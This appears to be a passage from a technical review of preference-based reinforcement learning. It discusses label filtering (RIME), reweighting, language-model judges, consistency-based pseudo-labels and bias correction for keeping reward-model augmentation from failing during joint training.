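The three-condition test needs still more runs because it compares the augmentation's effect across conditions. If runs are independent and have equal spreads, the difference between two effects has twice the variance of a single effect, so detecting a difference as large as a single effect takes twice as many runs per version. Starting both versions from the same random seed can reduce this number if their results are then positively correlated. This should work best on the recorded stream, where both reward models receive the same comparisons. In the full loop, two runs with the same seed may soon diverge.

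Replaying a recording requires no new labels and, if only reward accuracy matters, no new policy. But training 20 pairs of reward models on one recording measures the augmentation's effect on that recording alone. Training one pair on each of 20 recordings gives a much better estimate of the effect in a new run.

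## Changes that can make an augmentation work online

The right remedy depends on how tests show the augmentation fails under joint training. Filtering is for wrong labels, reweighting is for comparisons that no longer match the policy's behaviour, and outside judgments are for a reward model that has begun to reinforce its own errors. Researchers have tested most of these remedies in runs without cropping, pseudo-labels or ranked lists, so the claim that they can fix an augmentation is often an extrapolation.

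### Filtering wrong labels

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE in 2024, uses the reward model's predictions to find wrong labels. It measures the disagreement D between label and prediction with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a label of 0 or 1, D is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the clip marked as preferred. D is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

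The lower threshold comes from a short argument. If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives the better clip a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label names the other clip, whose probability is at most 1 − e^(−ρ). For a flipped label, D is therefore at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it kept at the previous update, and adds an allowance for changing data:

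$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta s$$

Here s is the standard deviation of D. Clips of unfamiliar behaviour tend to make the losses fluctuate, which raises s and makes the filter more lenient. The factor β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the filter at first keeps a label if the model gives the chosen clip a probability above about 2%, and later only if that probability is above about 6%.

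RIME reverses labels above a second threshold of 6.9, where the chosen clip has a probability below 0.001, and trains on the reversed labels. It ignores labels between the two thresholds.

This kind of filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the exploration bonus, scaled between −1 and 1. It then keeps this reward model along with the policy and its value estimates, whereas PEBBLE keeps only the policy. This warm start also reduces the drop in performance when the agent switches from the bonus to the learned reward.

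The ablation used five runs per setting. Walker figures are true returns, and Button Press figures are success rates in per cent.

| Components | Walker, 10% flipped | Walker, 30% flipped | Button Press, 10% flipped | Button Press, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 749 | 431 | 93.1 | 22.0 |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 92.7 | 25.8 |
| Both thresholds | 688 | 457 | 97.2 | 64.7 |
| Warm start and reversal | 886 | 492 | 89.8 | 35.1 |
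| Warm start and lower threshold | 842 | 693 | 96.9 | 51.4 |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 99.9 | 80.0 |

On Walker with 30% of the labels flipped, the full method gained 310 points, or about 3.3 standard errors. The warm start and the filter each helped little there on their own. On Button Press, where the judge supplied 20,000 labels instead of 1,000, the filter alone nearly tripled the success rate.

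With 10% of labels flipped on Walker, the filter without the warm start scored below plain PEBBLE. The difference is less than one standard error, but it points to a real risk. The model's early mistakes determine which labels the filter keeps, and the model then trains on those labels before making the next selection.

Suppose the reward model overrates crouching and gives a crouching clip a probability of 0.9995 against an upright one. If a judge correctly prefers the upright clip, D is 7.6 and RIME reverses the label. If the same run used SURF's pseudo-labels, similar unjudged pairs would pass even the strictest threshold of 0.999 and get the same wrong label. The combination would remove the corrections that could have shrunk the error. In Li and colleagues' tests, RIME's return on Cheetah was near zero when the errors fell on similar-looking pairs, which shows how badly such a filter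 can fail.

The filter also cannot catch a confident but wrong pseudo-label, because the label agrees with the model that produced it. It therefore makes sense to run the filter before the augmentation. If it discards a flipped full-length comparison first, none of that comparison's crops or inferred labels enter training. Sending the most suspicious labels back to the judge, instead of reversing them, would also avoid the crouching problem, but it would require extra questions. Cheng and colleagues tested neither proposal.

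Filtering does little harm when the labels are clean. With an error-free judge, RIME matched or exceeded PEBBLE's average on all four tasks tested. However, RIME adds several settings to tune, and on Cheetah it brought no average gain across five rates of random errors.

### Reweighting old comparisons

When old comparisons dominate the training set, importance weighting can make them count according to their relevance. Ackermann and colleagues weight each pair of responses by how much more often the current language model would produce it than the model that originally did:

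$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

If the current model is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair's weight is 6. If it is half as likely to write each, the weight is 0.25. The label stays the same, and the method needs no new judgments:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for 100,000 samples.
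2. Compute the weights under the new policy and refit the reward model to the original comparisons.
3. Reset the network that estimates values, and penalise further changes relative to the new policy instead of the original one.
4. Train the policy again, for two or three stages in total.

On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter language model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after three weighted stages, averaged over three seeds. A larger reward model served as the true objective. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family improved from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points.

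The weights may explain only part of the gain. In a single-seed ablation, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the first reward model and changing only the reference for the penalty gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. None of the versions refitted the reward model with equal weights, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of the weighting.

The weights were also nearly equal in practice. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so ratios between the new and old policies quickly become extreme. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio is about 130 for one response and 17,000 for a pair of such responses. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01. A weight falls to 0.9 only if the pair has become about 10⁴⁶ times less likely.

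Flattening the weights this way reintroduces some bias, but raw weights waste data. If 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the whole set is about as informative as 119 equally weighted comparisons. Reweighting also can't provide evidence about behaviour that appears in none of the old pairs.

For robot clips, the calculation would require the probability of every action under the policy that took it, and PEBBLE's buffer mixes clips from many past policies. It would also have to account for how often each policy reaches a clip's first state. When a judge is available, it is simpler to ask about recent clips, as QPA does.

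### Updating stored rewards and retiring derived labels

PEBBLE already recomputes its stored rewards after each reward-model update. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this contributes in a harder setting, where several judges have conflicting preferences. LEMUR trains one reward model per judge and a group of policies that make different trade-offs while sharing a replay buffer. On a two-objective version of Cheetah, turning off the recomputation modestly reduced return over five seeds. Removing the shared buffer hurt performance the most.

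Recomputing rewards takes only a pass of the reward model over the buffer, so it is worth keeping. But if the latest reward model is wrong, its scores are wrong throughout the buffer.

The same experiments suggest that old clips are not necessarily a problem. Adikari and colleagues drew all the comparisons from clips recorded in the exploration phase, yet LEMUR's policies came closer than any competing method's to policies trained on the true rewards. Varied early clips may be enough when the judges care about something simple, such as speed or low effort, that means the same thing in later behaviour.

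Where old clips do mislead, derived labels could lose weight as their clips age, while the judge's own labels keep their full weight. This proposal has not been tested directly. If ten sessions contribute equal numbers of derived labels, the newest session has 10% of the total weight without decay and about 30% if the weight halves every two sessions. Age should be measured from when the clip was recorded, because SURF assigns new pseudo-labels to old clips at every update. If the half-life is too short, the reward model may stop assigning low reward to falls, and the policy may start to fall again.

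### Labels from an outside judge

Retraining the reward model on the policy's recent responses does not help much if the reward model alone labels them. Ackermann and colleagues also tested RLP-SPG, a 2024 method that samples the policy's latest responses, adds synthetic preference labels and retrains the reward model on them. On summarisation, the 1-billion-parameter model won 57.1% of the time with this method, compared with 62.9% when the reward model never changed. Results varied widely between seeds, but RLP-SPG also did worse in two of the other three comparisons.

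An outside judge breaks this dependence because its mistakes do not come from the reward model. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, gave this role to GPT-4o-mini in joint training on eight simulated robot-arm tasks. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, works as follows:

1. A program turns two ten-step clips into text that lists the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target.
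2. The language model says which clip is better, then answers again with the clips in reverse order. The algorithm discards the pair if the answers conflict.
3. The language model writes an imagined trajectory that starts where the better clip started but comes closer to the goal.
4. The reward model trains on the judged pair and on a second pair, in which the imagined trajectory counts as better than the real clip.

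Early in training, both clips in a comparison usually show failures, and even the language model has trouble ranking them. The imagined trajectory gives the reward model an example of success before the policy has produced one. It need not obey physics, because the policy never trains on it.

On Button Press, its labels agreed with the true reward 58.2% of the time when it simply replaced PEBBLE's usual judge. The double check raised this to 64.8%, and adding imagined trajectories raised it to 72.3%. The second increase came from a helpful feedback loop rather than a better judge. As the policy improved, it produced more varied clips, which were easier to rank.

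The complete method succeeded about as often as PEBBLE with an error-free simulated judge, although it learned more slowly on some tasks. Success rates were poor without imagined trajectories. With imagined pairs alone, performance rose quickly but then often became unstable, so the judgments of real clips mattered too.

The language model's errors still enter training. Across four tasks, its labels were right only 65% to 72% of the time, and the double check discarded more than a third of the pairs. Tu and colleagues also tried keeping those pairs and labeling them 0.5, but this harmed the reward model. In the minimal model of feedback, a fixed outside judge adds to the fresh error b but not to the gain k. The method also only works for tasks whose state can be described in text. GPT-4o did better than the smaller model on the task where Tu and colleagues compared them, but it cost about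 20 times as much.

Labels that favour imagined behaviour become wrong once the policy outperforms that behaviour, as did the automatic labels that favoured human play in Atari games. An algorithm could guard against this by phasing out the imagined pairs as the policy's success rate rises.

### Pseudo-labels that must agree over time

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, keep self-made labels but make them harder to change. Their reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then a verdict of −1 or +1. Each round, it judges every pair eight times. The pseudo-label is the sign of

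$$\text{average of the current verdicts} + \text{average of the pair's past pseudo-labels}$$

If the current verdicts average −0.2 and the past labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the label is +1. If the two averages cancel, the pair gives no training signal in that round. A smaller reward favours critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair.

ConsistRM raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five reward-model benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for training on human labels. Removing the memory of past labels lowered accuracy to 70.4%, slightly below that of the untrained model, and removing any other component had a smaller effect. However, ConsistRM was not entirely free of human labels, because Liang and colleagues had used them to remove the pairs that the model already judged correctly every time.

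Memory suppresses errors that vary from round to round, but it also makes a consistent bias harder to correct. Suppose all past labels for a pair favour the crouching clip, so their average is 1. Even if all eight current verdicts favour the upright clip, the sum is zero and the pair only loses its label for that round. Reversing the label takes at least one more round of verdicts that strongly favour the upright clip.

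This could be a serious weakness in a joint loop, where the oldest labels come from the weakest reward model. Liang and colleagues trained on fixed pairs with no changing policy, so it is still unclear whether the benefit would hold in a joint loop. It is safer to use agreement over time to decide which labels to withhold than to treat it as proof that a label is right.

### Measuring the bias with trusted labels

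A small set of trusted judgments can show how biased pseudo-labels are. Suppose pseudo-labels favour the crouching clip in 70% of 10,000 unjudged pairs. On 100 similar pairs that a judge has also labelled, the pseudo-labels favour crouching in 68% and the judge favours it in 40%. The pseudo-labels overstate the preference by 28 points, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 42% for the large set.

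*ABC-Align* applies this idea to the gradient at every training step. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from an existing correction:

$$g = g_{\text{trusted}} + \lambda\,(g_{\text{pseudo, large set}} - g_{\text{pseudo, trusted set}})$$

The two pseudo-label terms cancel on average, so the correction introduces no bias for any fixed λ. But it can add noise. If the gradients from both kinds of label vary equally and have correlation r on the same pairs, the variance relative to using n trusted labels alone is

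$$1 - 2\lambda r + \lambda^2\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

where N is the number of unjudged pairs. With n = 100 and N = 10,000, a value above 1 in this table means that the trusted labels would do better alone.

| Correlation r | Full correction, λ = 1 | Best possible λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.41 | 0.91 |

The full correction therefore does harm when the correlation is below about one half. At a correlation of 0.3, any λ above 0.59 does harm. The best λ never does, but a program has to estimate it, and a small trusted set gives a poor estimate. Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Mani and colleagues that even a tuned correction can be worse than trusted labels alone unless the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on n.

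They also cite a limit on model evaluation that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025. When the automatic judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. A reward model that labels its own training pairs is in a similar position.

ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. It gives the trusted gradient a weight a between 0 and 1, which leaves a fraction 1 − a of the pseudo-label bias in place. With unlimited unjudged pairs, the best choice is

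$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V}$$

where B is the size of the bias and V is the lowest variance that an unbiased correction can achieve. A large bias pushes a towards 1. If B² equals V, half the bias remains and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased correction.

Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with trusted labels on 5% of the comparisons and pseudo-labels from models of varying quality on the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons.

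| Agreement of pseudo-labels with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling hurt results even when two thirds of the pseudo-labels were right. In the last row, ABC-Align gained 5 points with labels no better than chance, even though such labels should add nothing. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a side effect, such as less overfitting, or from variation between runs.

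A further experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to solve school mathematics problems, with a correctness check for some problems and only a noisy reward model for the others. ABC-Align re-estimated the bias from each batch. With checks on 5% of the problems, the model reached 72.1% accuracy, 1.5 to 2 points higher than with the unbiased correction. The policy changed during training but the noisy reward model stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't test a reward model that learns from its own labels.

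In a loop like PEBBLE's, the trusted set's pairs would also have to come from the same clips as the pseudo-labelled pairs, because a judge who never sees crouching can't reveal a bias towards it. The reward model must not have trained on the trusted judgments yet, or its predictions will match them too closely and the measured bias will be too small. The newest labelling session could supply this set if the algorithm picks the pairs at random and compares the reward model's predictions with the labels before training on them. Any bias that ABC-Align leaves in place would still reach the policy and could grow in later rounds.

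### Changing where the augmentation enters

Sometimes the same augmentation fails in one part of a system and works in another. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) give an example in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, although it concerns observations, not preferences. They trained two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. An actor chooses the actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. The experiment blended camera images with unrelated photographs during training updates, but never while the robot was acting.

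| Networks that received altered images | Success on training tasks | Success under visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.2% | 73.9% |
| Actor and critic | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Actor only | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| Critic only | 98.0% | 81.7% |

These figures are for the model π0.5. On the other model, GR00T N1.5, altering the actor's images also destroyed training, but altering only the critic's images did not. Blending in photographs left that model's success under visual changes at 66.0%, while shifting the image slightly raised it to 76.0% and combining the two raised it to 69.0%.

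Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that the altered images led the actor to bad actions, so the training algorithm clipped too many of its updates. Each setting had only one training run, in simulation, but the collapse on both models is far too large to be evaluation noise. Earlier work on small networks found that altering the actor's images helps, so the right place to apply augmentation can depend on the model.

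This study supports testing an augmentation on each network separately before abandoning it, which here takes a second pass through the large vision-language network. It does not show that cropping or pseudo-labelling will work if moved to another part of the system, because no judge compares clips in this study and the alterations change no preference label.

### From symptom to remedy

The accuracy and reward measurements from the three-condition test suggest this order of action:

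1. If the augmentation lowers accuracy even on the fixed dataset, filter the judge's labels before deriving others from them. If the wrong labels come from crops, keep more of each clip or suspend cropping until the policy succeeds steadily.
2. If accuracy rises on the fixed dataset but falls on the current policy's clips in the recorded stream, ask about recent clips and reduce the weight of labels derived from old ones.
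3. If the loss appears mainly in the full loop and pseudo-labels get worse each session, stop pseudo-labelling. Have an outside judge label random recent pairs, and resume only if a bias correction beats those labels alone.
4. If accuracy holds but the rewards flatten, reduce the smoothing or pair it with a constraint on the policy, as SEER does.
5. If the rewards remain accurate and well separated but the policy still collapses, check the policy's own training, including any alteration of its observations.
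6. After any repair, compare the result with an unaugmented run that receives the same number of judgments, including those spent on checking. If the augmented run is no better, drop the augmentation and spend the whole budget on judgments.

Collecting more labels helps most when many of them are wrong. With 30% of the labels flipped, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's return on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%. With 20% flipped, the same doubling raised the Walker return from 806 to 894 and left the Button Press success rate almost unchanged, at 92% and 93%. Filtering the labels can also reduce how many are needed. With 30% flipped, RIME did about as well on Walker with 500 labels as PEBBLE did with 1,000.
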